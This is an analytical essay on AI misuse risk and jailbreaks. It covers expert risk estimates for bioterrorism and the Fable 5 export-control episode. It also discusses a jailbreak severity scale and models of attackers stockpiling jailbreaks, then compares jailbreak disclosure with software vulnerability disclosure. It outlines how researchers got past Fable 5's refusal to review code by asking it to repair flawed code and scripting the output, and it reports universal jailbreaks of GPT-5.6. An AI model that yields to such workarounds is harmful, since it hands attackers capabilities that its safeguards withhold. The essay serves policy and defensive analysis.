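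Where data are missing, researchers usually ask experts. In Murray and colleagues' method, each expert gives a most likely value and a range for every input, and a computer combines thousands of random draws from those ranges. Murray and colleagues describe quantitative risk modelling for AI as still at an early stage. Suitable experts are scarce. For its hacking models, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, and used language models in place of experts for the others.

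*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 8,000 deaths.

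Righetti's 90% range for deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and better red-teaming would not narrow it. If a government accepted 1,000 additional expected deaths, a hypothetical limit used here for illustration, safeguards would have to prevent hardly any of the increase at the bottom of the range, about 92% under the central estimate, and more than 99% at the top.

Researchers have checked one of these expert judgements against an experiment. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half had only the internet, while the others also had language models from mid-2025, some with biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and forecasters to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was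 that 27% of the group with language models would complete all three core tasks. In fact, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40%.

Those percentages correspond to about four people versus five, so the trial could easily have missed a real doubling of the success rate. The models are also more than a year old. Still, a safety case that used the experts' median would have greatly overstated the uplift on these tasks. After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.2%. That may be reasonable, because laboratory skill is only one of several barriers, but it shows that even a direct measurement may not change the final estimate much.

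Experts can also underestimate AI's abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters predicted when AI would reach certain abilities. Most thought it would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025.

The same survey is one of the few attempts to estimate how much safeguards reduce risk. The median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also had measures against jailbreaks and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers and orders. These measures would remove almost 90% of the increase over the baseline of 0.3%. However, the experts judged them together, so the figure doesn't show how much of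 the benefit would come from preventing jailbreaks.

*Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) considers what an attacker does after getting an answer. It multiplies the severity of a harmful act by the chance that somebody could carry it out, which falls as the act requires more money, skill or equipment. A language model scored both severity and difficulty on five-point scales, and people checked a sample of the difficulty scores. The tested models refused requests about acts that are hard to carry out, such as building a nuclear weapon, much more reliably than requests about easy ones, such as a stabbing. Harmful requests in real conversations were mostly about easy acts.

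Chen and colleagues conclude that models' safeguards are prioritized backwards. This is a useful warning for developers who test mainly exotic threats. But a five-point severity scale doesn't show how much worse a catastrophe is than a lesser harm. If an expensive attack is 1,000 times less likely than a cheap one but would kill a million times as many people, its expected harm is still 1,000 times greater. Cost scores would be more useful in a safety case if researchers converted them into probabilities and measured severity in deaths.

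### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published a complete quantitative case, with a limit, a red-team curve, estimates of attackers and damage, and a resulting margin. Anthropic has perhaps come closest to promising one. When it introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it said its new Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The summary of the first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rates the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", without giving a probability or an expected number of deaths.

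The second report, in August 2026, also used verbal ratings, none of them above "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic did set out a more formal model for the risk that AI systems pursue harmful goals of their own. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes the treatment of chemical and biological weapons as less formal. Red-team results would be easiest to incorporate into the risk assessment for those weapons.

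A developer may hesitate to publish a full safety case because an estimate of expected deaths would attract lawsuits and headlines, and a detailed account of the threat could help attackers. It could still publish its limit on expected harm and its method, and show the sensitive inputs to an outside reviewer.

The August report also revealed a failure that no red team testing the public product would have found. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Clymer and colleagues' argument requires the safeguards in use to be at least as strong as those in the test. Anthropic raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk because of the lapse. In a quantitative case, it would have had to estimate how many contractors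 were would-be attackers and recalculate the margin. With a verbal rating, readers can't tell whether the risk had been 10% higher or ten times higher.

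## What happened to tested safeguards after release

Once a model is on sale, anyone can attack its safeguards, and the developer can respond by repairing them, restricting access or withdrawing the model. In June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government cut off foreign access to it because of a reported jailbreak. Four weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, although the AI Security Institute (AISI) expected further testing to find additional universal jailbreaks.

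### Fable 5 from release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and nobody had objected. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

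Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has read Amazon's report, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Anthropic says that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

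Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

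Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier to block what Amazon had reported. The government let a group of US organisations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. This was a static test of one known technique. The repair widened the classifier's margin, so it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

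### The government's reasons

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that issued the letter, defended it before a House committee in July. As S&P Global (2026) reported, he said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, makes such assessments. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the rules did not require them to.

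The letter gave little detail. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to all foreign nationals and did not explain which military uses it feared. The essay also expresses doubt that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export.

Officials went further in comments to Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), saying that the workaround had opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced Mythos model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic told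 Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

The technical evidence does not support the claim about Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic had eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, attempt the exploit demonstration, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result and chose to show Moussouris the report, but she serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee and risked her reputation by backing the same conclusion. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also called the reported capabilities "not cutting-edge".

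Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately describes CAISI's view, weak safeguards cannot explain the suspension. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the restrictions.

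### Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall

Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be enough reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if regulators applied that standard to everyone. That prediction is hard to dispute, since AISI's testers have found even universal jailbreaks in most of the systems they have attacked.

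A narrow jailbreak can still be serious if the one thing it reveals is a new flaw in software that millions of companies run. Anthropic's stronger defence is that Amazon's technique gave attackers only what they could already get from weaker models.

Officials had some reason for caution. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos 5's abilities from the public. Outsiders had got past one of those safeguards within days, and officials reasoned that foreign adversaries could do the same. A short pause to investigate would have been defensible, but the suspension lasted almost three weeks, when running the same requests on weaker models should take days at most.

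It also took the model away from defenders. Moussouris argued that nobody could remove the reported behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software, and the new classifier's extra false alarms partly support her argument. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, said in CyberScoop that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Nolan reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that companies would become less open with the government. That would be a serious problem, because government testers depend on developers for early access.

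### GPT-5.6 and the search for a common standard

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, on June 26, to around 20 partners at the government's request. OpenAI said such a process should not "become the long-term default" (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9.

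By then OpenAI had worked to block the universal jailbreaks that AISI had reported, although AISI expected to find similar ones. A source told Axios (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026) that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying "no such permission is required or granted", because an executive order of June 2 bars mandatory licensing of AI models.

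The table compares the two decisions with five standards that the government might have applied.

| Possible standard | Fable 5, June 12 | GPT-5.6, July 9 | Fits both decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers have found no universal jailbreak | Met | Not met | No |
| Known jailbreaks add nothing to what other tools offer | Met, on Anthropic's evidence | Unclear | No |
| The model is less capable than Mythos | Not met | Met, according to an official | Yes |
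| The developer has addressed every reported jailbreak | Not met | Met, according to OpenAI | Yes |
| The developer does what officials ask | Not met, according to officials | Met | Yes |

A test of safeguards alone would have led to the opposite decisions, since GPT-5.6 had the worse record against universal jailbreaks. Capability explains the decisions better. An official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because none had passed the bar set by Mythos. Demanding more protection for a more capable model is reasonable because a jailbreak could do more damage. But Fable 5 was just as capable when it returned on July 1, so capability can't be the only standard.

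The whole sequence of events, including Fable 5's return, is consistent with a standard that requires developers to fix every reported jailbreak. But a developer could meet that standard simply because nobody had looked very hard for jailbreaks, and a competitor could take a model off the market by reporting a trivial bypass. The events are also consistent with a standard based on cooperation with officials, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the executive order's voluntary process. Under either standard, a red team would have nothing to measure before release.

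### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that governments and companies needed a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
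- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work scores 0.

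The assessor adds the scores to place the jailbreak at one of five levels, from CJS-0, which means it poses no added danger, to CJS-4, which means it is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to use.

Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. The option to raise it matters because a secret, narrow and awkward technique can get a low total score even if someone has used it to find a critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic includes such a finding among its reasons to raise the level, along with a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon and one that becomes worse when combined with another. The ban on lowering the level also makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing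 result.

A jailbreak's level can still fall when somebody reassesses it. In the earlier Log4Shell example, the level drops to CJS-0 once every scanner can detect the flaw, even though the model did the same thing. By the same rule, Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would score CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could match its results.

This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but it makes the score depend on other companies' products. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, a critical jailbreak could score zero the next day. The public would be in more danger, and the first developer would have less reason to fix its own model. A score can also rise without any change to the model, since posting a secret technique online increases its discoverability.

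Software engineers have long used a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns against repeating its misuse. A high CVSS score does not mean that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and the score does not reflect where the affected software runs. For such reasons, the US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS scores. Similarly, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

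Resilient Cyber also questions whether AI companies should own a scale that rates flaws in their own products. It proposes OWASP, a non-profit that develops software security standards, as a better owner, though its author helped found the OWASP project he recommends.

The draft has since moved towards becoming an industry standard. Anthropic was using the scale's top level by September 1, when it said it had no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal for rating jailbreaks, which Ferreira reported on November 10, is also in the style of CVSS, and its criteria closely match three of the draft's axes. The objection about ownership remains, because the Forum is an industry group.

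### Recorded misuse and the speed of repair

Little is known about how much harm attackers have done through jailbreaks of these models. On June 12 Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm. The most serious allegation appeared the next day, when Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan adds that the group was suspected of using Amazon's jailbreak, but that it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

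Developers' reports of misuse, such as the one Anthropic published in September, cover only the accounts they caught. Many of those users may not have needed a jailbreak, because a criminal can ask for the same debugging help as any programmer. A victim who finds ransomware on a server usually cannot tell which model helped write it. The lack of confirmed disasters is mildly reassuring, but it does not establish how often attackers get past the safeguards.

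Data on repair times are almost as scarce. The new classifier for Fable 5 reached users 20 days after Amazon's call, although negotiations with the government may account for some of the delay. OpenAI needed at most 11 days to repair the missing biology refusals that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Neither repair took place while real attackers were using the weakness on a public model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, but it has not set deadlines for less severe jailbreaks.

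Nobody has published figures on how often repaired jailbreaks return in altered form. The best evidence is AISI's work on GPT-5.6, in which OpenAI improved the system after each round and AISI broke it again in the next. AISI's testers had inside access, and the published account does not distinguish variations on old attacks from new ones. Still, the repeated breaks suggest that OpenAI's repairs removed particular jailbreaks faster than they removed the underlying weaknesses.

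Outsiders can measure part of what happens to safeguards after release by repeating attacks on successive models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an expanded edition of *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, applies four families of attack to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and uses the same five judges for both. To measure how often attacks return, researchers would also need to give a red team a fixed number of hours to alter each patched jailbreak, then count how many work again.

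### Whether attackers save their best techniques

Attackers may also have working jailbreaks that they have not used yet. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to find and block, while waiting lets the attacker misuse a more capable model later. If attackers are waiting for these reasons, developers who judge by the attacks they see today would underestimate what attackers can do.

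The essay makes the trade-off precise with a simple model. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the time after which it has an even chance of having stopped working. Let τ be the time in which models' capabilities double, and assume that each doubling adds as much value to the jailbreak as it has today. The expected value of waiting for time Δ is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first factor shrinks as the jailbreak ages, and the second grows as models improve. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait,

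Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ,

or no wait at all if that is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, from METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. The results below follow from that figure.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance that it still works | Gain over using it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About one day | 99% | None |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 22% |
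| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 90% |

Waiting therefore benefits an attacker only if jailbreaks last longer than about three months, and the benefit is large only if they last much longer. Nobody has measured their half-life. The essay mentions an estimate of about five years for secret software flaws, but with a half-life that long, an attacker following the formula would wait almost seven years. Few criminals would wait that long, since they need money now and may be in prison by then. The formula also leaves out the option of using a jailbreak sparingly today and again on the next model.

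The argument fits intelligence agencies better because they already stockpile software flaws. The essay's author thinks it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups are doing the same with jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. Even without stockpiling, the author argues, the average attacker could become more skilled with each release, because skilled hackers who find today's models too weak to bother with may start attacking models once they become useful.

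To test the argument, developers could measure the half-life by keeping a sample of newly found jailbreaks out of their training data and trying them on each later model. They could also look for a burst of unfamiliar techniques in the first days after a major release. A burst would not be conclusive, because a new model also attracts new attackers, but it would be stronger evidence if the techniques also worked on the previous model.

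Old logs would help most, because a developer that discovers a technique could search them for someone who had tried it once or twice months earlier and then stopped. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for only 30 days, which is too short for this. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a newer option for businesses that combines automated misuse monitoring with no data retention. Customers have good reasons to want that privacy, but it prevents the developer from searching their conversations later.

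### Repair in place of a proven margin

Both OpenAI and Anthropic expect some jailbreaks to succeed and rely partly on catching them quickly. Software companies similarly release programs with unknown flaws and fix them as people report them. Supporters of this approach can also cite the proofs that no filter is perfect. If every safeguard has flaws, a developer may do better to spend its money on fixing them quickly than on another month of testing.

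How well this works depends on how long each hole stays open. Suppose attackers get a new working jailbreak once a month on average, at random times, and each one stays usable for d days. The share of the time in which they have at least one is

1 − e^(−12d/365).

If the developer finds and blocks each jailbreak within three days, attackers have a working one 9% of the time. This rises to 48% at 20 days and 95% at 90 days. These percentages rest on an invented monthly rate of new jailbreaks. Halving the repair time has the same effect as strengthening the safeguards enough to make jailbreaks half as frequent. Fast repair also shortens the time a jailbreak keeps working once attackers use it, which gives them less reason to save one for later.

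However, the count of days starts when an attacker first has the jailbreak, not when the developer hears about it. A jailbreak that one group keeps secret may go unfixed for months. Monitoring can miss it: OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 missed about a fifth of a deliberately difficult set of hacking cases. Developers can also overlook their own lapses. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological classifiers were not running on contractors' traffic.

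Developers can't repair the safeguards of an open-weight model after release as they can those of a hosted model, because anyone can download its parameters. They can't see how people use their copies, ban users or install a new classifier, and users can remove whatever safeguards came with the model. The developer of a hosted model can at least switch it off, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the letter. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded, so it has to establish before release that the model would be safe enough even without its safeguards.

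Detection also comes too late if an attacker needs only one success, because blocking an account does not erase an answer its owner has already copied. OpenAI argues that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, so frequent refusals and bans would get in the way. That may be true of most novices, but an expert who is missing a single step could need only one conversation. Nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread, so the damage would be harder to reverse than the damage from a hacked bank.

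For attacks that take weeks and cause limited harm, a developer could make a convincing case for release based on how quickly it repairs its safeguards, if it measured its response as carefully as its resistance to jailbreaks. It could hire a red team to misuse the public model without warning the monitoring staff, then record how many hours passed before somebody noticed and how many more before the attack stopped working. After a few dozen drills, it could compare the distribution of response times with the time a real attack takes.

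## Whether publishing attacks helps attackers or defenders

One reason to share attacks is that a developer can repair only the jailbreaks it knows about. Another is that outsiders can check the developer's claims only if they know which attacks the testers tried. But anyone can copy a jailbreak once it is online, so publishing evidence of how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards can reduce the effort required.

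When FAR.AI released its leaderboard, it published scores and a description of its method but withheld some attacks and the working details of the successful ones. This prevents attackers from copying the withheld material, but it also prevents readers from rerunning those attacks to check the scores.

Software engineers have argued about the same choice for decades, and they have data on what happens after somebody reveals a flaw.

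### Evidence from software flaws

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, begin with a simple model of an attacker's profits. In slightly altered notation, a working exploit costs C to build or buy, each attempt costs c, each success is worth v, and the attacker can make up to K attempts. A share n of computers has the flaw, and a share θ of their owners have installed the patch. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability n(1 − θ), and attacking pays if

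K × [v × n(1 − θ) − c] > C.

Publishing a flaw lowers C, because attackers no longer have to find it themselves. It also raises θ, because owners learn that they need to patch. Suppose an attacker can make 1,000 attempts at 1 cent each, a success is worth $10, and 20% of computers have the flaw. Before anyone patches, the attacker earns $1,990 after paying for the attempts, so buying a $500 exploit is profitable. Once 90% of owners have patched, the attacker earns only $190, which is less than the exploit's price. If somebody then posts working code and the price falls to $50, the attack is profitable again. Theory alone can't determine which effect is larger.

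The researchers used 14 honeypots, which are computers with no legitimate use, so hostile traffic is easy to recognise. They counted attacks on 328 software flaws during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. Releasing a patch reduced attacks on flaws that were already public, but for secret flaws it caused a spike in attacks that then gradually declined. A likely reason for the spike is that the patch shows attackers where the flaw is before most owners have installed the fix.

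The results for newly revealed flaws, which matter most here, are based on only about 33 cases, because 38 of the flaws were secret at the start and five at the end. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

Publication can also make vendors fix flaws faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that did not go through CERT/CC, a centre that has passed researchers' reports to vendors since 1988. This may be because the centre had close contacts with vendors, or because it handled the more urgent flaws.

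The largest set of attack data comes from intrusion detection systems, which raise an alert when network traffic matches a known attack. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms and summarised the results for LSE Business Review. When people who found a flaw told everyone at once, attacks started sooner and reached more firms than when they told the vendor first. The attacks also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Ransbotham and Mitra infer that telling everyone at once made defenders act faster, since attackers move on when an attack stops working. They decline to conclude that either policy is better.

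The same total number of attacks can still cause unequal harm. A bank with a security team may cope with an early burst of attacks, while a small clinic that patches once a month may not. An alert also records only an attempt, not whether the attacker got in.

*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) used the same kind of data earlier to study companies that buy flaws from researchers and report them privately. Of 13,249 flaws, 345 had come through these companies. Attackers were as likely to exploit these 345 eventually as any others, but they started later and made fewer attempts. This gives some support to paying researchers to report privately. However, flaws were not assigned to the two routes at random, and researchers may have sold the kinds of flaw that attackers found less useful.

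All these data are old, and attackers have become faster. In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) recorded attacks on 63 newly published flaws across about five million internet addresses from 2021 to 2023. They found that coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and vendors prepare a fix before publishing, worked less well across many vendors than earlier research on Microsoft had suggested. It succeeded only 56% of the time by one measure, which checks whether events such as the fix and the first attack happened in the right order. But detection rules would have stopped 95% of individual attacks, assuming defenders installed new rules automatically, because most attacks came after the rules were ready. In the Log4Shell case, public discussion of how to fix the flaw led to attacks before users had a fix.

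### What is different about jailbreaks

The software evidence shows that much of the danger comes from the weeks between a patch's release and its installation. A hosted AI model has almost no delay, because the developer repairs one system and every user gets the repair at once. In the mathematical model above, θ jumps from zero to nearly one. Publishing a jailbreak after an effective repair should therefore be safer than publishing a software flaw after a patch.

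| | Ordinary software | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs the fix | Each owner | The developer, for everyone | Whoever runs each copy, if they want to |
| What attackers learn from the fix | They can take the patch apart | They can only probe the new system | They can examine any new version |
| What potential victims can do after publication | Patch, or switch the program off | Very little | Very little |

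The usual case for publishing security flaws is weaker for jailbreaks. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its software can protect itself, but a person who might be harmed by a biological weapon can do nothing useful with a jailbreak prompt. Publishing jailbreaks can help the public only indirectly, by putting pressure on developers, teaching other researchers, or showing customers and governments how weak a safeguard is.

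A repair may also cover only one form of an attack. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. They instead reused the mechanisms of published jailbreaks in new wording, and attackers can do the same. Ordinary software has this problem too. PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026) describes how Luke Jahnke published an attack on the Ruby programming language that chained together several pieces of existing code. Maintainers patched enough pieces to break his chain, and he built a new one from pieces they had not patched.

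Experts disagree about how quickly developers can block a whole mechanism. Google has said that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods can block a class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the safety non-profit MATS Research, has found universal jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both sides may be right about different jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute's testers broke GPT-5.6 again after every round of repairs, which suggests that blocking a few examples is not always enough.

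A jailbreak that works on one company's model can also work on other companies' models. In FAR.AI's tests on Grok and Gemini models, some techniques raised the success rate across models and domains, while others helped only in some cases. If a researcher publishes as soon as one developer has fixed its model, the other developers' models may still be exposed. If five affected developers each had an independent 90% chance of finishing a fix within three months, there would be only a 59% chance that all five finished on time.

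Delaying publication until there is a fix achieves little for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies already in use. Publishing an attack on one may also do little extra harm, because users can remove its safeguards anyway. The greater danger is that the same jailbreak works on a more capable hosted model.

No developer appears to have repeated the honeypot study for jailbreaks. Doing so would be easier than the original study, because every attempt on a hosted model passes through the developer's servers. After a technique appears online, the developer could count how many accounts try it each day, how many succeed, and how long the attempts continue after the developer fixes the flaw. It could also compare published techniques with similar ones it learned of privately.

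### The case for each kind of disclosure

Full publication makes most sense when private reporting has failed, because public embarrassment may be the only way to make a company act on a serious report it has ignored. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A developer may have a legal reason to stay silent, because a record of known risks could later help someone sue it for negligence.

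Posting the working prompt would be a terrible way to cause that embarrassment, though. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains members in jailbreaking so that models will help them repair weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Such people would benefit directly from a prompt that still works. Full publication is much easier to defend when the jailbreak reveals only what weaker models or ordinary searches already provide.

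In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the developer a limited time to fix it, and then publishes. This keeps some of the pressure on the developer without giving attackers a head start. In software, the limit was traditionally a few months, and researchers could warn other affected parties in the meantime.

A disclosure deadline works because the developer believes the researcher will publish. With a chemical-weapons jailbreak, the developer might reasonably doubt this, since few responsible people would post one that still worked. The researcher therefore needs a threat they would carry out. They could promise to announce that an independent expert had confirmed a severe jailbreak and that the developer had left it open for 90 days. That would embarrass the developer and help attackers much less than publishing the prompt would.

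The case for private reporting under a secrecy agreement is strongest where a single leak could contribute to mass deaths. A developer can pay researchers well, check who they are, and give them inside access that it wouldn't give to strangers. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market. Ransbotham and colleagues' results on software markets also favour paid private reporting. But the software flaws they studied eventually became public, whereas a permanent secrecy agreement can hide a jailbreak even after the developer has fixed it. Customers then never learn how bad it was or how long the repair took.

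Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company about its own faults, especially without a guarantee of payment. Her objection matters in practice because some of the best testers may refuse to sign.

Publishing only results is still useful to customers and governments. A hospital choosing a model can see from FAR.AI's scores that two of the four models did much worse than the others, even without the prompts. Attackers can also use the scores to choose which model to try first, but a determined attacker could find that out with little effort. The more serious weakness is that readers must trust the tester. For example, they can see that FAR.AI's launch post and technical report are inconsistent about Grok 4.5 in biology, but they can't rerun the attacks to resolve the discrepancy.

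An announcement without details gives readers even less information. In July 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny announced a jailbreak that he would not release yet. Withholding it kept people from copying it, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the technique was universal or whether it produced anything an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. The announcement could still encourage others to search for a jailbreak, since they now had reason to think one existed.

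Pliny could have made such a claim checkable without releasing the prompt. A researcher can publish a cryptographic hash of a prompt, which is a short string computed from its text. If the prompt is long and unpredictable, the hash doesn't reveal it. Once the prompt is released, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the researcher had exactly that text when the hash was published. The hash can't show that the jailbreak worked, so someone trustworthy also has to run the prompt while the model is still vulnerable.

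### What developers let researchers report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed leading developers in early August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. The table shows both companies' terms at that time.

| Channel | Who can use it | What they may publish | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Nothing without consent | Yes |
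| Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Nothing without consent, even after a fix | Yes |
| Anthropic's hacking channel for Fable 5 | Anyone | Findings, once timing is agreed | No |
| Google's feedback buttons and legal form | Any user | No disclosure process | No |
| xAI's safety email address | Anyone | No disclosure process | No |

OpenAI's terms state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement). Neither company's weapons bounty clearly lets a participant warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Participants also can't see the scale used to grade the severity of their findings, and the company that does the grading would look better if the grade were low.

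Anthropic opened its hacking channel after the government suspended Fable 5. Researchers who use it don't have to sign a secrecy agreement, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between this channel and the weapons bounty to outside pressure. Safety is also a reasonable argument for the difference, because the damage from a biological attack is harder to reverse. That argument supports keeping weapons prompts secret for longer, but it doesn't explain why bounty researchers may not say that a jailbreak existed once Anthropic has fixed it.

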